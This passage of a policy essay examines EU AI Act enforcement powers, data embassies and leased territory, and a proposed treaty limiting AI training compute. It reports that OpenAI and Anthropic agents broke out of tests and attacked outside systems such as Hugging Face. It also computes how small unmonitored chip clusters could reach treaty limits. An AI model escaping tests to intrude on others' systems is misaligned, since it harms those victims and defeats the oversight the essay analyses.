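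Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion after recording it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

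In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers measures against a model, and Article 101 covers fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to every offence.

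### An invented model, from notification to an order

Suppose that Northgate, a Californian developer, trains a model called Heron and sells access to it in Europe. Its customers include a German hospital group and the German army.

1. Northgate has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that Heron will pass the threshold. It may argue that Heron, unusually, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to believe it.
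2. The AI Office talks to Northgate about its safeguards. The European Commission describes these technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice".
3. Somebody raises an alarm. An Estonian company that has built a product on Heron can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which needs at least a simple majority of the panel under the rules on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database.
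4. The Commission requests documents and sets a deadline. It can fine Northgate for an incomplete or misleading answer.
5. If the answer is not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office evaluates Heron. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, but it does not need the Board's consent.
6. The Commission asks Northgate to reduce the risk, restrict sales of Heron, withdraw it or recall it. If Northgate offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can accept it and make it binding.
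7. If Northgate refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its answer and may fine it.
8. Northgate can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. For an evaluation, the European Commission may demand access to Heron's weights and to the machines that run it, and may require Northgate to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Northgate gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

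No government has a veto at any step. Formally, the Commission is 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who decide by majority and may not take instructions from their national governments. Member states have transferred to it the power to apply rules that they make collectively. Their ministers vote on legislation, and a committee of national officials votes on regulations like the one that set out this procedure.

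The regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can then order interim measures after only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, and can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This power may be vulnerable in court, because neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. Northgate could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the Parliament and the Council never granted. The Commission would reply that its power over a model is useless if it can't act in time.

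Even this shortcut stops only sales of the model and does not stop its training. The Commission might try to classify a pause in training as a "mitigation measure", but no court has ruled on whether it can.

### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

Developers have had to follow the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went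 to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but later confirmed that it had written to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose software had attacked other organisations during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent the two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it did so because, although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission has far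 more legal authority than Australia had in June, but it still depends largely on developers to notice and report what goes wrong.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, about five months earlier.

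The delay partly reflects legal uncertainty. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents were still in tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers them, and legal experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) also question the reach of the Commission's powers. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

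The Act's text gives the Commission some support, since Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its use. But on the official's reading, whether the Act applies to a test depends on where the agent goes. The Act would cover an agent that broke into a server in Lyon but not one that broke into a server in Canberra, and the developer cannot know in advance which the agent will choose. If the companies fight the case, the Court of Justice will have to decide what the exemption covers.

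### What the members keep

| Right | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Set rules | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| License | Nobody at Union level, and members probably cannot require a permit either |
| Inspect | The Commission, by evaluating the model |
| Halt | The Commission can keep a model off the market but has no clear power to stop training |
| Punish | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
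| Hold the chips or weights | Developers, though the Commission can examine the weights |
| Act against a defaulting state | The Commission can sue a member in the Court of Justice, which can fine it |
| Have the last word | The Court of Justice and several national courts each claim it |

Under the EU Treaty, national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and the AI Act does not cover systems that a state uses only for defence or security. This exception is limited, because the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The exception also gives states less freedom from the Act when soldiers and hospitals use the same model.

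National authorities still enforce most of the rest of the Act, although amendments in 2026 reduced their share. According to Mondaq, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Member states can also act under other laws, as Italy's data-protection authority did in 2023 when it made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

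Each member state has a vote in the Council, where a law usually needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. A state that dislikes the Act can look for allies to change it, but only the Commission can propose an amendment, and the Parliament must also approve it.

The Act may have taken the right to license frontier training runs away from member states without giving it to the Union. It creates no permit for such runs. According to its preamble, it also prevents members from restricting the development of AI systems unless it authorises them to, so a French law requiring a permit for a frontier training run would probably be challenged in court.

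A state that wants to take back the supervision of AI models on its own has to leave the Union. It would then also leave the single market, and developers would probably give it less attention. Members transferred their rights to the Union one at a time, but Article 50 only lets them withdraw all of them at once. The right to leave therefore gives a government much less control over any single power than it seems to.

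### The German court and the last word

Germany's Constitutional Court has never fully accepted *Costa*. In its Lisbon judgment of June 2009, it allowed Germany to ratify the Lisbon Treaty but called the member states the "masters of the treaties". The Union has only the powers that members confer on it and cannot enlarge them by itself. The court therefore reserved the right to decide whether an EU body had exceeded its powers or an EU act had damaged the core of Germany's constitution. It treated the freedom to leave the Union as evidence that members were still sovereign, which is close to Bodin's test of whether the giver can recall a power.

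The judgment also listed areas in which a state needs room to govern itself for its democracy to be meaningful: criminal law, the police and the army, the main decisions on taxes and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools, family law, the media and religion. The court said that integration in these areas had to leave enough for national parliaments to decide. It said it chose them partly because democracies had long regarded them as their own business. The list does not include supervising AI companies, but deciding which model the army may use could fall under it.

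In May 2020 the court used the power it had reserved. The European Central Bank had been buying government bonds since 2015 and had spent more than €2 trillion on them. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018. The German judges ruled, by seven to one, that this judgment was "not comprehensible", because the Court of Justice had not seriously weighed the programme's economic side effects against its aims. They also ruled that both the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank had exceeded their powers. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part within three months unless the European Central Bank showed that its purchases were proportionate.

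The Court of Justice replied that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg", where the court sits. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank let German officials see documents about its reasoning. The German parliament said in July that it was satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds.

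In June 2021 the Commission opened a legal case against Germany over the ruling. It closed the case that December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to use every means available to avoid a repetition. The promise offered limited assurance because a German government cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to rule, and that court and the EU's Court of Justice both still claim the final say.

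### Pluralism and an urgent order

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher who later sat in the European Parliament, was not worried by the lack of a single highest authority. In a 1993 lecture, *Beyond the Sovereign State*, he argued that Europe had moved past the idea that one authority must stand above all the others. He built on Hart's rule of recognition. German judges follow one such rule and EU judges another, and neither legal system owes its validity to the other. Each court can therefore be right by the rules of its own system, and no higher rule settles which system prevails. This view is called legal pluralism. MacCormick also doubted that a state's loss of sovereignty must be somebody else's gain, and compared sovereignty to virginity, which one person can lose without another acquiring it. The missing licence for training runs is a fair example of a power that states have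 lost and nobody else has gained.

Pluralism describes the bond dispute well. Neither court gave way on principle, but each had reasons not to push the other too far, and officials found a solution that let both save face. MacCormick saw that courts might one day conflict, and in *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999) he suggested that international law could provide a framework, with arbitration if necessary. That weakens his position, because an arbitrator whose ruling bound both courts would have final authority.

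Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech, who study European law and politics, object that pluralism suits governments that want to escape control. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose independence was itself in dispute, rejected the primacy of EU law in terms similar to the German court's. If each court can be right by its own rules, it is hard to explain why the Polish tribunal was wrong. Pluralists can answer that the tribunal abused the doctrine, but they then need a standard for recognising abuse and somebody to apply it.

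An urgent dispute would be a harder test. The bond programme had run for five years before the German court ruled against it, and taking another few months to settle the matter did little harm. Suppose instead that Heron's agents are breaking into hospital computers, and the Commission orders Northgate to take Heron off the market by midnight. The German defence ministry depends on Heron and says the order intrudes on national security.

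EU law is clear that the order binds at once and that a lawsuit does not suspend it unless the EU courts order a suspension. German law mostly leads to the same result. In 2010 the Constitutional Court said that it would declare an EU act void only for an obvious and serious excess of power, and only after giving the Court of Justice a chance to rule. Getting that ruling usually takes more than a year, and Heron would be obsolete by then.

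But the German court can also move fast. On 26 March 2021 it stopped the German president from signing a law that Germany needed to pass before the EU could borrow €750 billion for its pandemic recovery fund. It lifted the ban less than four weeks later. If the court similarly ordered German authorities not to help enforce the Commission's decision on Heron, both the order and the decision would be in force in Germany. Northgate would probably obey the Commission, which can fine it 3 per cent of its turnover. The army might keep running a copy of Heron on its own machines.

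An urgent order can therefore work without agreement on who has final authority, provided that everyone accepts who decides in the meantime. The Union has such a rule, and German judges have usually respected it, but no treaty can force them to. The rule matters more for AI than for bonds, because whoever decides in the first few weeks may in effect settle the matter permanently.

### Power over outsiders

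Much of the power that member states pooled under these rules was power over foreign companies. Most of the companies that the Commission supervises are foreign, and the most powerful are American. Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known European exception. Estonia had little hope of supervising OpenAI alone, so it gave up a right it could hardly have used and gained a share in the power of a market of some 450 million people.

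Member states were less willing to accept binding rules when their own companies were at stake. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising AI company in Mistral, then seven months old, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The three governments lost most of that argument, but their resistance suggests how the United States or China might respond if asked to accept similar rules.

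The Commission's power over foreign companies comes mainly from their wish to sell in Europe. It cannot forcibly enter a laboratory in California, and a company that stays out of the European market largely escapes the Act. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European regulation. For companies that do sell in Europe, fines are a real but limited threat. The largest possible fine for OpenAI would be slightly under €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

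A developer's home state can also hinder EU oversight. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access because the United States had temporarily blocked exports. According to ZDFheute, an EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that this could happen again, and another said that Europe's dependence on the United States affects how the Commission enforces the Act. Bloomberg expects that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

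The AI Office is also understaffed. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Union should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would help the Commission read what developers send it and test the models it can access.

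## Leased territory and data embassies

Members of the European Union pooled authority over particular subjects but kept their territory. Under a lease, one state governs a place while another keeps title to it. A jointly supervised training site would need a similar arrangement, because the data centre must be in some state's territory and the host's police can reach it before the other parties can. Fowler and Bunck cited two old leases, at Panama and Guantánamo Bay, as evidence that sovereignty can be divided.

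### Two leases of 1903

Panama declared independence from Colombia on 3 November 1903, under the protection of American warships. Fifteen days later its envoy in Washington, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed a canal treaty with the United States, just before a delegation from Panama could arrive. Bunau-Varilla was a French engineer with shares in the old French canal company. The preamble of the *Isthmian Canal Convention* (1903) treats Panama as sovereign over the territory. But Article III, reprinted in American Heritage's *Treaty provisions*, gives the United States all the rights it would have there "if it were the sovereign", and excludes Panama from exercising any of them. William Howard Taft, the secretary of war, called what Panama had kept "titular sovereignty". The zone was ten miles wide and the grant had no end date. The United States paid $10 million, plus $250,000 a year from 1913.

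Cuba leased land to the United States because the Platt Amendment required it to, as the opening of the Office of the Historian's *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903) records. Under Article III, the United States recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" and Cuba consents to American "complete jurisdiction and control" while the occupation lasts. The land was for coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose", according to dwkcommentaries' *Resolution of Issues Regarding Cuba-U.S. Lease of Guantanamo Bay* (2015). The *Lease to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (1903), signed that July, banned commercial enterprises from the base, although a McDonald's has operated there since 1986, and set the rent at $2,000 a year in gold.

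The Guantánamo Bay lease has no end date. Under the 1934 *Treaty of Relations*, its terms stand until the United States and Cuba agree to change them. Cuba has title to the land but cannot recall the rights it gave up, so the lease transferred those rights rather than delegating them. The Cuban government calls the base illegal. Since the 1959 revolution, it has cashed only one of the annual rent cheques, which are now for about $4,085.

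### Boumediene and "de facto sovereignty"

In January 2002 the United States began holding terrorism suspects at Guantánamo. Justice Department lawyers had advised that federal courts probably could not hear cases from foreigners there, because the base was outside American sovereign territory. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born Bosnian citizen imprisoned at the base, sought habeas corpus, the right to have a judge decide whether a detention is lawful. The government answered that Cuba was sovereign at Guantánamo, so the Constitution did not protect foreigners held there.

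The Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four in June 2008. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that foreigners detained where the United States had de facto sovereignty, or actual control, had a right to habeas corpus, according to Oxford University Press' *Boumediene v. Bush*. Kennedy accepted that Cuba held legal sovereignty, but did not think this settled the case. If title decided everything, he reasoned, the government could give up title to a territory, lease it back, and govern it free of the Constitution. He also weighed the prisoners' status, the places of capture and detention, and the practical difficulty of holding a hearing. A lower court ordered Boumediene's release that November.

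The ruling let both states be sovereign at Guantánamo in different senses, which the law professor Anthony Colangelo describes as a problem of "concurrent sovereignty". The ruling also left unclear how much control a state needs over a place abroad before its courts must review what its officials do there. Opinio Juris' *What is De Facto Sovereignty?* (2008) sets out six possible readings. The narrowest covers places that are American territory in all but title, of which Guantánamo is almost the only one, while the widest covers anywhere the United States exercises power.

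A federal appeals court chose a fairly narrow reading in 2010, when it refused habeas corpus to foreigners held at Bagram air base in Afghanistan. The United States had leased Bagram for as long as it wanted the site, much as it had leased Guantánamo. But the judges saw no sign that it meant to stay permanently, and Bagram was in a war zone, so similar leases led to opposite results. Hernández-López argues in *Boumediene v. Bush and Guantánamo, Cuba* that Guantánamo's odd legal status has heavily influenced the case law on detention.

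### How bargaining power moves to the host

The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt, in *Contracting States* (2009), explain deals like these as incomplete contracts, which do not cover everything that may happen because the parties either cannot foresee it all or cannot agree on it. Cooley and Spruyt therefore separate use rights, which let a state do particular things with a site, from control rights, which include the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A host can let a foreign navy use a harbour while keeping control of the harbour itself.

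Their account predicts that such a deal will change over time:

1. Before it signs, the user can choose between several hosts, so it gets good terms.
2. It then builds docks, runways or launch pads that it cannot take away.
3. When the term runs out or something unforeseen happens, the host can ask for more. The user will pay almost anything up to the cost of leaving.

American bases in the Philippines followed this course. In 1947 the United States obtained them rent-free for 99 years. In 1966 the two governments shortened the term to end in 1991, and in 1979 the United States promised $500 million in aid over five years. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty by 12 votes to 11 in September 1991, and the Americans had left by the end of 1992.

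Panama is a harder case for the theory because it had kept neither control rights nor an end date, but its position still improved. Treaties in 1936 and 1955 raised the annual payment to $430,000 and then to $1.93 million. In January 1964 a quarrel over flying the Panamanian flag at a school in the Canal Zone turned into riots in which more than twenty people died. President Jimmy Carter and General Omar Torrijos, Panama's ruler, signed new treaties in 1977, and the US Senate approved them by 68 votes to 32, one more than needed. The Zone ceased to exist on 1 October 1979, and Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999, though the United States kept a permanent right to defend its neutrality. Carter had argued that holding the canal against a hostile country might take 100,000 troops. The people who lived around the canal gave Panama leverage despite the terms of the 1903 treaty.

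Cuba tried to use similar leverage and lost it. In February 1964 Fidel Castro's government cut off the water supply to Guantánamo. The United States brought water in by ship, then built a plant to make its own from seawater, and Cuba had nothing else to withhold. A user may also resort to force. Russia rented its naval base at Sevastopol from Ukraine, and in 2010 gave Ukraine cheaper gas in return for extending the lease to 2042. Four years later it annexed Crimea, including the base. So the host gains bargaining power only if the user still depends on it for something and is not prepared to seize the site.

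### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia set up the first one under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in June 2017. Estonia runs most of its government online and has a much larger neighbour that has occupied it before, so it wanted copies of its essential registers, such as those for land, population and taxpayers, somewhere an invader could not reach. The servers are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state.

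According to *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025), Estonia and Luxembourg needed a separate treaty because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, did not clearly cover a stand-alone data centre. The treaty makes the server rooms inviolable. Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's consent, and may not search or seize the equipment or data. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

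Mando Rachovitsa, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), takes the arrangement as evidence that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its own territory. That is true of the data, which Estonia governs as it would at home, but Estonia's right over the premises is mainly an immunity. Luxembourg has agreed not to use its enforcement powers in certain rooms, and Estonia has not gained the right to police them the way the United States polices Guantánamo. Luxembourg could agree to this easily because the stored data, such as a copy of the Estonian land register, poses no threat to it.

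### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) proposed offering any approved country a similar arrangement. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which was open to public comment until 14 May (CST, 2025), provides for three kinds of "hub", each a data centre or a separate, clearly marked part of one. The terms below come mainly from Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

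| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it, and for whom | A foreign government, for itself | A company, for itself or its subscribers | A provider in Saudi Arabia, for its customers |
| What it needs | A treaty with the foreign government | A treaty, and a Saudi agreement with the company | Saudi approval, but no treaty |
| Whose law governs | The foreign government's | The foreign government's, for the company's services in the hub | That of the customer's home state, for the customer's content |
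| Whose courts can give orders | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Those of the customer's home state |
| Time to move out after termination | As the treaty provides | As the treaty provides | 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

The virtual hub is the most unusual because it gives foreign courts a role inside Saudi Arabia. If a French bank kept its records with a Saudi provider, a French court could order the provider to disclose or preserve them, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order once it was final, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*. French courts and officials would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content, but not over the building or the company that runs it.

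Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over the hubs. Its officials could enter a private hub in an emergency such as a fire. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a clause that would let them "take action" over a virtual hub if they reasonably thought its content could harm the Kingdom or any other state. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect the Kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", as quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Another clause rules out any reading of the law that would prejudice Saudi sovereignty. Saudi Arabia would thus delegate authority over the data but keep final authority. Customers would have to trust it to use that power rarely, since a host that expelled one of them without a good reason would soon lose the others.

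As of late November 2026, there was no sign that Saudi Arabia had adopted the law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that it was "not yet enacted" and described a similar offer by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The law firm CMS lists it as a draft in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Computer Weekly reported another motive for the proposal. Some analysts and people in the industry expected embassy status for foreign computers to help the Kingdom obtain AI chips that the United States restricted.

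### What a jointly supervised site would need

The Luxembourg agreement and the Saudi draft protect data placed in another country, and neither was written to oversee AI training. CMS notes that the Saudi draft does not regulate AI systems or model governance. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, suggests that a Saudi hub could let the EU's AI Act apply there without complicated procedures. A foreign court might use the draft's rules to order a provider to preserve training records, or even to disclose model weights, since "customer content" includes software and data. But these are powers over stored material, and the draft contains no procedure for stopping a computation.

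If five states set up a training centre in one of them, State H, and wanted to supervise it together, their treaty would have to add several provisions.

The first is a right for inspectors to enter. Joint supervision depends on admitting officials from several governments, whereas a data embassy works by keeping officials out. If the site were simply inviolable, even H's police could not enter to stop a dangerous run. H needs to consent to inspections in advance, for as long as the treaty lasts, so that it cannot refuse inspectors once they find something.

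The site also needs one set of rules for training. A private hub has only one guest country, so it can follow that country's law. Five guest countries would need to agree either on common rules or on using one member's law.

Someone must be able to order a halt, and someone on the site must carry it out. Relying on the Saudi draft's promise to enforce final foreign judgments would be far too slow, because an appeal can take longer than a training run. The treaty would have to make halt orders binding immediately, with any challenge heard later, as with the European Commission's orders over models. It should also specify whether H's right to enter in an emergency applies when a model is breaking into outside computers, and who decides that this is happening.

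*Boumediene* is a reason to name a court with jurisdiction over the site. An engineer detained by the site's guards, or a developer whose run the agency has stopped, will want a judge to review the decision. H might answer that it had given up jurisdiction, and the other four might answer that the site was not their territory. American courts took more than six years to settle whether the Constitution's guarantee of habeas corpus applied at Guantánamo, and their answer did not extend to Bagram.

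Finally, the terms of exit have to suit AI training. A notice period of 120 days is sensible for moving a bank's records, but in that time a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips could perform about forty times the training compute set as a threshold in the EU's AI Act. If H gave notice and the treaty otherwise stayed in force, the developer could finish a frontier model before anyone had to leave. Training should therefore stop when a member gives notice, and the remaining time should be used only to move people, equipment and data. The treaty would also have to settle who then gets the chips and the weights, which is a central problem for any jointly owned project.

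### Who could cut the power

State H could cut the site's power regardless of the treaty's terms, as long as the site drew its electricity from H's grid. Under the Saudi draft, the Kingdom would promise to protect a private hub's connectivity and resources. A training site would need the same promise, so that H could not use the power supply to extract better terms. It would also need an exception requiring H to cut the power if the agency asked.

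The other four states might prefer to build their own power station, much as the Americans at Guantánamo chose to supply their own water. The station would have to be large. Stargate UAE, a computing cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, is to draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The station's fuel would probably still come through H. If the site did become independent of H, the members would lose their simplest way to stop a run that the operators refused to stop.

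Cutting the power stops a training run but does not destroy the model. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights so that a fault does not erase weeks of work. They would lose only the work done since the last save, and anyone with the saved file and enough chips could resume training elsewhere.

States can also interfere with sites they do not host. The United States lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). In November 2026 it introduced restrictions to stop companies using overseas data centres to get round its chip controls, and President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). If the United States cut off supply, chips already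 in place would keep running, but the site could not easily replace or add to them.

A government can also give orders to the company that runs the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, measured by investment. It notes that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it, and suggests that operators could check whether AI companies follow rules and enforce those rules. Operators could do the same at a joint site. But if the operator were American, the US government might be able to stop a run that H and the agency had both approved, unless it had bound itself not to.

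An enemy can also shut a site down. EnterpriseAM reported that strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. In September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. A copy of the weights in another country would protect the members against such a loss or against a host that seized the building. It would also give whoever held it the means to resume a run that the agency had stopped.

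## A proposed treaty against superintelligence and its inspections

A treaty about one shared site would leave every other data centre under the control of its host. In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a draft agreement meant to cover nearly all of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers know how to control such a system, which could take decades.

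Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry is allowed to run a risk anywhere near that size. Their case therefore does not depend on proving that superintelligence would be lethal. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce the dangerous model, so the limit has to be set low. The experts' estimates are opinions, though, and a government that put the risk at one in ten thousand would find the agreement's burdens hard to justify. It asks states to give up far more authority over AI training than the EU's members have given up, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

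### What the agreement would forbid

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model | 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training | 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Connecting AI chips in one cluster | 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap on new training is a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models, and private companies could keep their chips, whereas the planners of 1946 wanted an international body to own the mines and plants.

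A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is the largest that could escape monitoring. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse form of arithmetic that saves time. If the developer gets useful work out of half of that capacity, which is realistic but optimistic, the cluster needs two years to reach the cap:

- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
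- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days

Training a new model up to the legal limit on 16 chips would take about four years at 16-bit precision, which is a comfortable margin. The margin for further training of existing models is much smaller, because the same chips would reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days. Somebody could therefore download a powerful model released before the agreement and retrain it past the limit in under eleven weeks, using machines that inspectors don't monitor.

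Better training methods would shrink both margins. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now, and the 16 chips could finish it in nine days.

For this reason, the agreement also restricts research. States would have to ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. They could not fund, publish or teach such work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries and could place auditors in some organisations. Governments would give foreigners part of their control over what people may teach, and Hobbes thought that a sovereign who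 gave up that control would lose everything else.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. American law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946, it has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech.

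### Two governments and everyone else

The agreement would have an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, and a technical body to do the daily work. The council would act only when all its members agreed, and any member could veto a decision of the technical body. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council, but they would have no vote, and under Article XIV the council could amend the agreement for everyone.

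Suppose Brazil joins on these terms and a Brazilian university wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. The university would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Brazil would have given two foreign governments its right to license such a run, and those governments could also rewrite the rules. Brazil would come close, on this subject, to what Anzilotti called a dependent state, one on which another state can legally impose its will.

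Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would pool their rights. A Chinese inspector could refuse to approve a run in Texas, and an American inspector could refuse one in Hangzhou. Once a run had started, each government would have much less power over the other. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities, but the United States could veto an order against an American developer.

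MIRI has also produced a version that shares power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with most decisions needing only a majority. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Brazil would have more say under this version, but the United States and China could each be outvoted, and the plan would not work without them.

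Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which complicates its inclusion in a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying nuclear practice, in which Taiwan admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear arrangement is a strong example for basket theorists, since Taiwan exercises one of a state's rights without general recognition as a state. But under the AI agreement, China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, would be one of the two governments supervising the island's factories.

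A state could withdraw from the treaty "in exercising its national sovereignty", but it would not regain the rights it had given up. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making such chips. The other states could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Britain, by contrast, regained its powers over AI when it left the EU.

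A departing government would surrender its chips only if it chose to cooperate. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would pass the training cap in less than three hours, so a government that kept its chips could break the main rule before others had time to object. Scher and colleagues mention three remedies that they left out of the treaty text: switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, locks that would stop new chips from working unless several states kept approving their use, and placing important data centres in third countries.

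### Inspections in two existing treaties

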